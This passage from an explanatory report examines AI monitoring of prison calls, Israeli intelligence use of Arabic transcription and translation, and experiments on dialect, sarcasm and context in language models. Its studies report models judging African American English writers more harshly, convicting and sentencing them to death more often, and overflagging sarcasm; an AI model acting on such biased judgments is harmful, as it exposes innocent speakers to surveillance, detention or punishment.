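| Smuggling calls that staff found | 40 | 10 |
| Smuggling calls that the records treat as harmless | 60 | 90 |

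A model trained on these records would learn that calls from wing A are four times as likely to concern smuggling, although the true rates are equal. If the men there share a dialect, a language or a home town, the model can treat those features as signs of crime. Staff who follow its flags will listen to even more of wing A's calls and find more smuggling there. These finds will seem to confirm the model's predictions and will be used to train its next version.

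Testing the model against the same records would not expose the fault, because the test would score the model as correct when it ignored the 90 smuggling calls in wing B that nobody heard. To fix this, staff can listen to and label a random sample of calls from both wings, whether or not the software flagged them. This is slow because, with smuggling in one call out of 100, a sample of 1,000 calls would contain only about ten examples.

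Keyword lists have a similar weakness, since investigators add the words they already expect criminals to use. LEO calls Verus a "non-biased, objective tool" because it examines only the words in the transcript, not the caller's identity. But words can reveal a lot about a caller's identity, as the search for "mara" shows. LEO also told critics that Verus was not a biometric tool, but it now sells Verus Voice AI, which identifies callers by their voices.

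A spokesman for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group in New York, told Signal Ohio that monitoring software in Ohio's prisons had falsely flagged Black and other minority prisoners disproportionately often. The article gives no figures, and without a random sample of unflagged calls, neither the group nor the companies can determine whether this is true.

### Speakers who know they are being recorded

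Unlike the students and chatbot users in earlier cases, who often seemed unaware that anyone else would read their words, prisoners hear a warning before every call, so those with something to hide have reason to avoid plain language. Some called synthetic marijuana "no show" because it does not show up on a drug test. Prisoners can drop a term once investigators learn it, and officials told Francescani that slang can change from month to month.

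Many people incriminate themselves anyway, like the man who read out the code to his camera case. Monitoring therefore works best on people who are careless, impulsive or too desperate to mind who hears them, and this desperation may be why suicide prevention features so often among the successes. Organised smugglers can escape it more easily. Shaffer said that prisoners buy contraband mobile phones partly to avoid recording, and that the price of those phones had risen.

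DefenseScoop's *Pentagon exploring AI to monitor military inmates' phone calls* (2026) reports that the military prison complex at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, is seeking AI that can identify when new slang replaces plain words for crimes or drugs. One way to do this is to compare the words that appear around each term. If "no show" begins to appear near the same weights, prices and names that used to surround "spice", an older term for synthetic marijuana, the software can flag that the two terms may mean the same thing.

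This method finds possible code words but does not establish what they mean. Prisoners who trade packets of noodles talk about amounts, prices and debts, as drug dealers do, so the software might flag "noodles" as code for a drug. Once an investigator suspects a code, innocent talk can look like good cover. An investigator who believes that "window" means methamphetamine may take a prisoner's long complaint about a broken window as a sign of cunning.

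Some checks can separate code from ordinary talk. A request for "half a gram of window" makes no literal sense, so it is much stronger evidence of code than a sentence that does. The supposed meaning should also fit the speaker's other calls. The best check is for investigators to write down what they think a call means before they search, as the police in Birmingham in effect did when they told a court what they expected to find. These checks are especially important because an officer may later explain the code to a jury.

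### Calls with lawyers

Calls between prisoners and their lawyers are confidential, and prisons are not supposed to record them, but this protection often depends on a list of phone numbers. In New York City's jails, lawyers send their numbers to the Department of Correction, and Securus puts them on a "do not record" list. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Issues Review of an Investigation by City Department of Correction (DOC)* (2023) describes how the list failed.

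In December 2020 the Bronx Defenders, a public defenders' office, found that material prosecutors had disclosed before trial included recordings of its lawyers talking to clients. A Securus employee had chosen the wrong privacy setting, which blocked recording from one location but not from the city's other jails. Brooklyn's public defenders found the same problem two months later. The department also mistook a new list from the Legal Aid Society for a duplicate and never passed it on. Between March 2020 and February 2021 the errors affected 322 phone numbers and 3,928 calls.

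The investigators concluded that the errors were unintentional and affected only a very small share of privileged communications, since the list held more than 270,000 numbers. But many of those numbers probably belonged to lawyers whom no detainee called that year. It would be fairer to compare the errors with the total number of calls that detainees made to their lawyers, which the report does not give.

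Securus changed its default so that the protection applies at every jail, created a website where lawyers can look up their numbers, and began having a second employee check a fifth of new entries. The company was also sued in other states. Signal Ohio reports that Securus paid $880,000 to settle a case in California, and that Securus and the private prison company CoreCivic paid $5.3 million to settle two cases in Kansas. In Maine, Securus recorded nearly 1,000 lawyers' calls at four jails, but a judge dismissed the lawsuit because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company did so intentionally.

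LEO says that Verus "cannot access or monitor privileged communications". This can be true only if the phone provider hasn't recorded them. If a lawyer's number is missing from the list of numbers not to be recorded, the software receives the call like any other. Some jails also searched for the Spanish word for lawyer, which would tend to bring up calls in which prisoners discuss their cases with relatives. Those calls are generally not privileged.

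### When a recording reaches prosecutors

Ohio's lawmakers approved $1 million for a pilot that will transcribe and analyse prisoners' calls and open the data to every law enforcement agency in the state. Brian Stewart, the legislator who chairs the House finance committee, was not worried about calls with lawyers because a court would probably refuse to admit the recordings. However, a prosecutor who has heard a defence strategy can use it without playing the recording in court. The defence can object only if it finds out, and defence lawyers in New York found out from the prosecutors' disclosures.

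Pullen notes that prosecutors can introduce transcripts of non-confidential calls at trial. A call can also lead to a new charge. Rory McBryde, a Michigan prosecutor whose company uses ChatGPT to transcribe jail calls, said that men held for domestic violence often phone their partners to threaten them or to tell them not to testify. Both are crimes, and the recording may be the best proof.

A flag need not be evidence in such a case, because the jury can hear the call. The accuracy required should therefore depend on how the output is used. According to a Justice Department privacy document about Veritone, another transcription tool, transcripts used only for bulk keyword searches need little or no human correction. That is sensible if somebody listens to the recording before acting. Fort Leavenworth, however, wants its contractor to produce reports with "evidentiary or operational value",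 and a report accurate enough to help an investigator decide where to listen may not be accurate enough to use in court.

Prosecutors also have to show who was speaking. Phone systems usually attribute a call to the personal code that the caller entered, but prisoners share, swap and steal these codes. LEO built Verus Voice AI to detect this. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the company's promise that qualified staff will review every finding with its offer to search all conversations for any voice an agency uploads. Voice matches are also uncertain, and they may extend to people who have never been in custody. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees (SCOOP)* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that US immigration authorities want to build voice profiles from archived calls, including profiles of the people who answered.

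Prisons can discipline people without a jury, so a mistakenly flagged call can lead to a cell search or a move to harsher housing before any case reaches a jury. Many people in jail have not been convicted of anything. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, points out that prosecutors get recordings of calls from people who can't afford bail, while people who can afford it call from home.

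## Intercepted Arabic conversations and a mistranslated post

The Israeli police officers who arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post in October 2017 had read only a machine translation of it, whereas an investigator who plays a flagged call from an American jail can usually understand the conversation.

On October 15 the man posted a photograph of himself at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. He was smiling beside a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette. He captioned it "good morning" in colloquial Arabic, which Facebook's software translated as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, noticed the mistake only while questioning him, and released him after several hours.

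Yotam Berger broke the story in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reporting that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest. The Independent cites Haaretz as saying that the district police acknowledged a translation error, but Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) says they would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's details. Facebook admitted the error, and one of its engineering managers apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo (*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*).

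### How a greeting became an attack

The caption was a single word, roughly *ysabbihhum*. Commenters on the linguistics blog Language Log's post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) explained that it literally means "may He make them spend the morning". It is short for a common spoken blessing that asks God to give people a good morning, with the words "God" and "good" left out.

Facebook never explained publicly how its software turned the greeting into "hurt", and the commenters offered three guesses. Changing one Arabic letter gives "may He slaughter them", but the software should then have produced something stronger than "hurt". Dropping one letter gives a verb that can mean "strike" or "hurt", which fits better. One commenter also found a dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning", that nobody uses in conversation. Under all three guesses, the software had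 been trained on too little spoken Arabic to recognise an everyday greeting and chose a reading more common in its training data, much as speech recognition can turn "gum" into "gun".

The Hebrew wording made matters worse because the verb, which can mean to harm someone or only to hurt their feelings, is related to the ordinary noun for a terrorist attack. An officer reading it would have had that association in mind when he looked at the photograph.

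Police thought the bulldozer in the photo supported the translation because attackers had used such vehicles before. But a builder's photo of himself at work is quite likely to include a bulldozer, whatever he thinks of the settlers, so the picture added almost nothing to the evidence. Any Arabic speaker could have quickly cleared up what the caption meant.

### The model that Unit 8200 trained

The Israeli army has since tried to build software that understands spoken Arabic much better. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian, described a large language model under development at Unit 8200, the army's electronic surveillance unit.

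Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, spoke about the project at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said the team had tried to collect all the Arabic data that the state had ever held. He recalled the team's early excitement about software that would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". But existing models handled only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, so the army would have to train its own "on the dialects that hate us". Sayedoff may have meant that as a joke, but a system that treated a dialect as a sign of hostility would have the same fault as one that learned to treat a particular prison wing as suspicious. Ori Goshen, who co-leads the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project as army reservists.

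The rest comes from anonymous sources. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and one said its training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Most of the conversations had no intelligence value, and most of the people on the calls were not suspected of anything. A security source gave the example of someone phoning to say he was waiting outside a school, which is useless to an analyst but "gold" for training, because so little everyday spoken Arabic is available online.

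Officers would ask the model about particular people. Goshen said that an intelligence agency could use such a tool to find out whether two people had ever met, or whether someone had committed a particular act. He conceded that these models often give answers that make no sense. A plausible wrong answer, such as that two men had met, would be harder to spot.

The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started to use it. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* describes a chatbot, possibly an early version of the model, that analysed Arabic reactions to Israel's killing of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. The chatbot sometimes missed modern slang, so officers who specialised in dialects had to refine it. It also sometimes gave wrong answers, such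 as pictures of pipes instead of weapons.

### What sources said about arrests

The claims about arrests concern smaller language models that the army already used to transcribe, translate and search conversations. Two sources told +972 Magazine that these models helped find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Of these, only a desire to attack comes close to a plan to act. Another source described a model that searched for words indicating "troublemaking", and said the army had tried to predict who might throw stones during raids.

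Commanders in the West Bank could now read intercepted material in Hebrew and choose suspects from it, without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centres. Sources said this had significantly increased arrests, and one described a commander who simply wanted 100 arrests a month in his area. The investigation includes no figures that separate the software's effect from the war's, and the war by itself gave the army reasons to arrest more people.

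The sources said that in the West Bank a vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, and they considered this a more pressing problem than accuracy. In administrative detention, the army holds someone for six months at a time, without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose. Translation errors are especially hard to correct under these rules, because a detainee who doesn't know which sentence the army is using against him can't point out that the software mistranslated it. The building worker got out within hours because police questioned him about his caption and he could tell them what it said.

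The army declined to answer specific questions. Its spokesperson said professionals led a "rigorous process" to ensure the intelligence was as accurate as possible, but gave no error rate.

### Rating text messages for danger

Unit 8200 was rating Palestinians' messages before it had a large language model. In August 2025 a second joint investigation, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, described a system called "noisy message", which collected text messages and rated how dangerous each one was. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* adds that the system flagged messages containing certain keywords. Nobody has published the keywords, how the system calculated its ratings or what share of its flags were correct.

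Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from 2021 to 2024, had pushed for wider surveillance after a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. In a book published in 2021, he wrote that an attacker sometimes doesn't know even a day beforehand what he is going to do. If he is right, the earlier messages of such an attacker contain no plan for software to find. Software can find anger or despair in them, but these are common among people who never attack anyone.

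The unit also moved recordings of millions of calls to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This part of the investigation is better documented, because the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft files in addition to the reporters' 11 interviews. Several sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". If the army screened calls at that rate, software that wrongly flagged one call in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false positives an hour.

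Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives, and one officer found it reassuring that the system would catch someone saying "I want to become a martyr". Another, who had served in the West Bank, said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Both accounts may be accurate, since a large enough archive will contain real warnings and something compromising about almost anyone.

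Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The army said Microsoft had never stored or processed data for it, but the leaked files contradict this. According to Amnesty International, Microsoft later reportedly ended Unit 8200's use of some of its cloud storage but continued to supply other products to the Israeli defence ministry.

### Grips, payments and watermelons

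An Israeli intelligence officer, speaking anonymously, described a wartime translation error to the Associated Press for an investigation published in February 2025. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". The translation software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation at first missed the mistake. The officer, who was there by chance, caught it. He said people who had talked about payments might otherwise have ended up on target lists.

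A listener could resolve the ambiguity from the rest of the conversation, but someone who reads only the translation may not know there is an ambiguity, as with Watts's "in my sights".

The army says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call it uses to identify a target. As the grip example shows, the reviewer can miss an error, perhaps because a fluent translation leads him to interpret the Arabic the same way. Reviewers may also be short of time. In Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, a shorter version of the investigation, the officer says he saw targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The reporters note that listening to the original audio takes an extra step.

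The same officer found that the only evidence against several people was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, attached to their profiles. It listed at least 1,000 school students due to sit an exam.

An accurate translation can also mislead. The Washington Post reported about 14 months into the war that Hamas members often used *batikh*, "watermelon", as code for a bomb, and that the army's software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" asked a person familiar with the work. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic tools failed to interpret important slang.

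The Post's sources also said that Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists as it hired engineers, and that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or a program. A commander who doesn't know that a sentence is a machine translation has less reason to ask someone to check it.

### Why translation multiplies the difficulty

Arabic speakers grow up with a local dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic at school. The two differ in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, and speakers of distant dialects may not understand one another. Dialects have no single accepted spelling, so the same greeting can be spelled in several ways, some of which look like other words.

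Software can misinterpret idioms even when it gets every word right. A Lebanese or Syrian grandmother may call a child *to'borni*, literally "may you bury me", which expresses the hope that she will die before the child. Translated literally, it sounds like a wish for death. "Martyr" is ambiguous because Palestinians use the word for civilians killed in air strikes as well as for fighters. A person who says after a funeral that he wants to be a martyr may be announcing a plan or grieving.

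Translation can also hide errors that a transcript would have revealed. The software may turn a nonsensical Arabic transcript into a fluent Hebrew sentence, and someone who knows only Hebrew has no way to notice the error.

Published tests show how often transcription, the first step, goes wrong in the region's dialects. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 systems on new recordings that could not have been in their training data. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) compares freely available models on 14 varieties of Arabic. *Sada-ASR* (November 2026) compares a new system of that name with Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2.

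| Test | Dialect | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ghahroodi and colleagues | Levantine (Jordanian, Lebanese, Palestinian, Syrian) | 33.6% |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Palestinian | 45.6% |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Syrian | 11.2% |
| *Sada-ASR* | Lebanese | 23.1% |
| *Sada-ASR* | Syrian | 20.0% |

For comparison, the best systems average about 4.4 percent on the public English leaderboard. The Arabic figures come from different recordings, so they can't be ranked against one another. The gap between Palestinian and Syrian Arabic in the second test is so wide that it probably reflects the recordings as well as the dialects.

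Some of these errors are harmless. The Sada system tends to write the Lebanese word for "more", *aktar*, in its standard form, *akthar*, which counts as a wrong word even though the meaning is the same. On the Levantine recordings, the best system got 33.6 percent of words wrong but only 14.5 percent of characters, which means many of its wrong words were close in spelling to the right ones.

Intercepted calls are probably harder to transcribe than the Levantine recordings, in which speakers, mostly young adults, described pictures one at a time. Phone calls have worse sound, and callers interrupt each other and refer to things only they know about.

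A perfect transcript would not solve the problem either. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 language models on questions in several Arabic dialects and found that they did substantially worse than on questions in standard Arabic or English. Telling a model which dialect it was reading did not reliably help. Unit 8200's model may do better, because it learned from the kind of conversation missing from these models' training data, but the army has published no test of it.

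## Experiments on dialect, sarcasm and missing context

Software can transcribe every word correctly and still misjudge the speaker. To study these errors separately from transcription errors, researchers give models typed text or clean recordings of known sentences. Most of the experiments concern dialect and sarcasm, and far fewer test what happens when the software doesn't have the rest of the conversation.

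### "Give me a lawyer dog"

People make such errors too. When New Orleans police questioned Warren Demesme about alleged sexual assaults of children, he told them he knew he hadn't done it. If they thought he had, he said, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". The officers kept questioning him, and he made incriminating statements. US police must stop an interview once a suspect clearly asks for a lawyer, so the defence argued that the statements were inadmissible.

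The Louisiana Supreme Court declined to hear *State v. Demesme* (2017) and gave no reasons, but Justice Scott Crichton wrote a separate opinion calling Demesme's words an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'". "Dog", often spelled "dawg", is a familiar way to address a man, common in African American English (AAE). Nobody had misheard Demesme, and a comma after "lawyer" would have made the request plain on paper. Crichton's wording attributed the ambiguity to the dialect, though a judge might have found some in Demesme's "if".

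### Harsher judgments of the same message

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people heard a Black speaker give an alibi. They judged the speaker more criminal and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in standard American English.

Classifiers can pick up such judgments from the people who label their training examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. Annotators were significantly less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them it was in AAE.

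Tweets in two dialects may differ in content as well as in grammar, so a stricter test changes only the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". The researchers put each tweet into a phrase such as "a person who says this tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various next words. For each word they could then compute:

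association with AAE = average over all pairs of log (probability of the word after the AAE tweet ÷ its probability after the standard tweet)

A word is associated with African American English (AAE) if a model is more likely to produce it after AAE text. Across 12 models, the newest of them a 2023 version of GPT-4, the words most strongly associated with AAE were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that researchers had recorded among Americans since 1933. They included "lazy", "stupid" and "aggressive". When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, it produced only positive words.

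Hofmann and colleagues then gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1 percent of those who wrote in standard English. When the models had to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7 percent of AAE writers and 22.8 percent of standard English writers.

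These rates are not a guide to how software would behave in a real case. A tweet about bad dreams is not evidence of a crime, so a sensible judge would acquit everyone, but the models convicted most defendants in either dialect. The difference between the dialects matters more, because the tweets in each matched pair meant the same thing. Out of every 100 defendants, the models convicted between six and seven more when the tweets were in AAE.

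Larger models understood AAE better but associated it with worse traits. Training on human feedback, the usual way to make a model polite and helpful, led GPT-3.5 to describe African Americans more favorably than its predecessor did, but it did not improve the model's associations with AAE. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and Standardized American English equally.

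Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in both varieties and asked the models whether each message expressed anger and whether it was toxic. All 19 models judged the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, and 18 of the 19 judged them toxic more often, by an average of 9 points.

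All the models read the same 20 messages, so their agreement is less conclusive than it may seem. Törnberg also created the AAE versions by systematically applying features from a list, such as "ain't", double negatives and a missing "is". Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes, so the gap may be narrower for someone who uses only one or two.

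Törnberg ran a second experiment on short biographies in which only the person's name changed. Black names made 18 of the 19 models more likely to call the person aggressive, but only by about 1 point on average. The models rated people with Black names as slightly more employable than people with white names, yet rated writers of AAE as much less employable than writers of standard English. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check. An agency that tested its software by swapping names would therefore miss most of the bias. In these experiments a person's words were enough to produce bias, which weakens LEO Technologies' claim that its prison system is objective because it examines only a caller's words.

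A gap of 9 points would be serious in a system that screens for threats. In the earlier example of a million messages with 100 real threats, the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages, and about 0.9 percent of its flags were right. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless messages in AAE, and threats were equally rare among them, only about 0.1 percent of its flags on those messages would be right. A harmless message in AAE would be ten times as likely to be flagged as a harmless message in the earlier example. Nobody has published such a figure for threats, and the real gap could be much smaller, since calling a message toxic is a milder judgment than calling it a threat.

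### When software ranks messages

Police and prison staff often have to decide which of several flags to deal with first, and software can rank them. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that models show more dialect bias when they compare messages. They asked three models to score 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with a version in African American English (AAE), from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including aggression and rudeness. When a model rated each tweet alone, it rated the AAE version worse on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate margin. When it rated the two versions together, the gap generally widened. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half on average.

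The effect may be weaker in a real queue of flagged messages, where the messages would differ in content as well as dialect. The effect is still a reason for agencies to have software score each message separately.

Naming the dialect did not make the models fairer, although it had made Sap's annotators fairer. When a model rated tweets one at a time, the label made little consistent difference. In side-by-side comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model favoured standard English more strongly when the prompt identified the dialects.

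Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to give both versions of a tweet the same score. The training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits. But when the retrained model rated tweets one at a time, the gap grew for aggression and rudeness, the traits closest to what a threat detector is meant to detect.

The bias also affects other varieties of English. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten openly available models 260 sentences in four varieties and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, did better than standard American English in the tenant test, but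 worse as the relationship became more personal. The bias therefore seems to depend on a variety's prestige as well as its speakers' origins. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the results may partly reflect how a model imitates Nigerian English.

Reward models, which score a language model's draft answers during training in place of human judges, may be one reason why training leaves the bias in place. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate at matching human preferences on African American texts, and often preferred mainstream English.

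### Adding the sound of the voice

Transcripts lose laughter and tone. An agency could keep them by giving the software the recording itself, and many newer models accept sound directly, but these models don't necessarily make much use of the sound. *AHELM* (2025) compares 14 such models with three simpler systems that transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. One of the simpler systems ranked sixth of the 17, partly because it recognised words better in noise and partly because most of the tasks need only the words.

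Sarcasm is a better test because the tone can contradict the words. No single tone marks it in every language. *Spoken in jest, detected in earnest* (Gao, Nayak and Coler, 2025), a review of 40 studies, reports that English speakers tend to slow down, speak louder and lower their pitch when they are sarcastic. Studies of Cantonese differ on whether pitch rises or falls.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested how sound changes a model's judgments. They used 1,202 English clips from sitcoms and 2,705 Mandarin clips from stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic, and first removed the audience's laughter. The models received each clip in five forms:

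- the transcript alone
- the voice alone
- the voice through a filter that left its melody and rhythm but not its words
- the transcript with the full voice
- the transcript with the filtered voice

For Qwen3-Omni, an openly available model, adding the full voice to the transcript raised false positives by 9.8 percentage points in English and 8.6 in Mandarin. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the sound did not improve the detection of real sarcasm, but their detailed results show that misses fell by 7.5 and 9.7 points. False positives therefore rose more than misses fell in English, and slightly less in Mandarin. The voice mainly made the model more likely to report sarcasm, which would cause more errors in ordinary conversation, where sincere remarks greatly outnumber sarcastic ones.

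The false alarms came from clips with a higher pitch and irregular pauses. To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers took sincere clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8 percent and lengthened the pauses. Two Qwen models then labelled 34 to 61 percent of the English clips and 19 to 41 percent of the Mandarin clips as sarcastic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made the same error on 5 to 17 percent of clips. The models treated higher pitch as a sign of sarcasm, although in the English recordings genuine sarcasm had a lower pitch than sincere speech.

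If a threat detector treats sarcasm as a sign that the speaker isn't serious, these errors would make it miss threats. Frightened or angry people often raise their voices and pause unevenly, and a model that mistakes this for mockery could dismiss a sincere threat or a plea for help. This remains a guess, because Chen and colleagues used performers' lines, not threats.

### Words against delivery

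A second experiment separated the words from the way people said them. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 3,960 Mandarin and 690 English utterances from television series and made four versions of each. The first was the original. The second kept the words but flattened the prosody, mainly the pitch and loudness. The third kept the melody of the voice but blurred the words, and the fourth flattened the prosody and blurred the words. The researchers ran each test with and without the text of the preceding dialogue.

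The table gives Qwen3-Omni's results. Each figure is the probability that the model scored a randomly chosen sarcastic clip higher than a randomly chosen sincere one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Version of the clip | Mandarin, clip alone | Mandarin, with preceding dialogue | English, clip alone | English, with preceding dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.780 |
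| Words kept, prosody flattened | 0.688 | 0.756 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| Prosody kept, words blurred | 0.549 | 0.682 | 0.370 | 0.499 |
| Both removed | 0.471 | 0.673 | 0.343 | 0.486 |

Without the preceding dialogue, the model did much better with the words than with the prosody. Three other models that accept audio showed the same pattern on a smaller Mandarin dataset.

The English figures below 0.5 are largely due to clip length. The sarcastic clips averaged 5.8 seconds and the others 4.5, and the model gave lower scores to long stretches of unintelligible speech. After Sun and colleagues corrected for length, results were still better with the words kept than with the prosody kept, by 0.135 in English and 0.148 in Mandarin.

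The model responded to prosody. Restoring the melody to blurred clips raised the sarcasm score for about 75 percent of the Mandarin clips and 83 percent of the English ones. But scores rose almost as much for sincere clips as for sarcastic ones, and the model still labelled every clip sincere. A company could therefore show that its software reacts to tone of voice without showing that the software understands tone.

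Both experiments used performers, who may signal sarcasm more clearly than people do on prison phone calls. Gao and colleagues found that most studies rely on television series, which are cheap to collect and sound more natural than studio recordings. The largest dataset they list contains 15.2 hours of speech.

### Sarcasm in writing

Typed words carry no tone of voice. Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, tested whether hate speech detectors can cope with sarcasm in Turkish. They collected 479 entries about Greeks, Jews and Israel, and refugees. The entries came from Ekşi Sözlük, a discussion site where users write comments under a shared title. Three annotators labelled whether each entry was hateful and whether it was sarcastic. Under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, one hateful entry pretended to sympathise with the refugees, saying they "got tired while fleeing the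 war" and deserved to enjoy themselves.

The researchers trained four classifiers on existing collections of Turkish hate speech. They gave GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B written instructions instead of training them. The table shows results for the two language models and one typical classifier. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and catch rates.

| Model | Literal hate caught | Sarcastic hate caught | Harmless literal entries flagged | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged |
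|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, a trained classifier | 79% | 37% | about 14% | about 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

The trained classifiers took the politeness literally, and all four missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, including some with implied threats. The language models caught most of the disguised hostility, but they also flagged over half of the harmless sarcasm, often because they misclassified mocking political criticism as hatred. Watts's remark about President Johnson was also political mockery. If a school or police force replaced an old classifier with a language model, it would probably miss fewer veiled threats but have more people questioned over jokes.

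The entries can't show how often either error happens on the site as a whole. Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose titles where they expected hostility, so the collection contains far more hate than an ordinary sample would. They gave the language models only one set of instructions, and a stricter definition of hate might have reduced the false alarms.

### How far people agree

A model's score depends on how people labeled the test examples, and they often disagree. For the Turkish entries, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm. Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. The value for sarcasm is just below that range, although all three annotators were native speakers who knew the site and the aims of the project.

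The annotators settled nearly all their disagreements by discussion, and a majority vote decided the last five. Each entry therefore has a single answer, which doesn't show how hard the entry was to label. A model marked wrong on an entry may have given the same answer as one of the annotators did at first. Gao and colleagues say that datasets of spoken sarcasm are so small partly because it is hard to get annotators to agree.

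Even perfect agreement among readers would show only how they understood the words. Most datasets don't record what the writer meant. Metin and Keküllüoğlu mention an exception from 2020, a dataset by Oprea and Magdy in which writers labelled their own sarcasm. Writers may misremember or make excuses, especially if they are in trouble, but they can still give evidence that a panel of strangers can't.

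None of these studies measures agreement on threats. The courts' divisions over Watts and Chambers suggest that it would be hard to reach.

### What context adds

The earlier turns of a conversation show what a remark refers to. "I'm going to kill him" means something different after "He ate your sandwich" than after "He's parked outside again". Earlier turns also show whether the speaker raised the subject, as the teasing before the Fairview girl's joke did.

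The audience matters because people choose their words for listeners who know them. If a man talks about shooting his boss, a friend who knows he hates guns will interpret it differently than a stranger would. The friend will also interpret the same words differently if the man sends them to his boss.

The history between speaker and listener affects how a remark is understood. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that listeners understand sarcasm more easily when they expect it from that speaker. A record of earlier threats or blocked accounts is a reason to take a remark seriously, as it was for Coles Whalen.

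Few experiments add or remove context, and their results are mixed. In *CLASH*, adding the preceding dialogue raised Qwen3-Omni's score on the original Mandarin clips from 0.734 to 0.774, but in English only from 0.775 to 0.780. When the model had to answer yes or no, adding the dialogue slightly improved a combined measure of its accuracy on sarcastic and sincere clips in Mandarin but lowered it in English, from 0.690 to 0.658.

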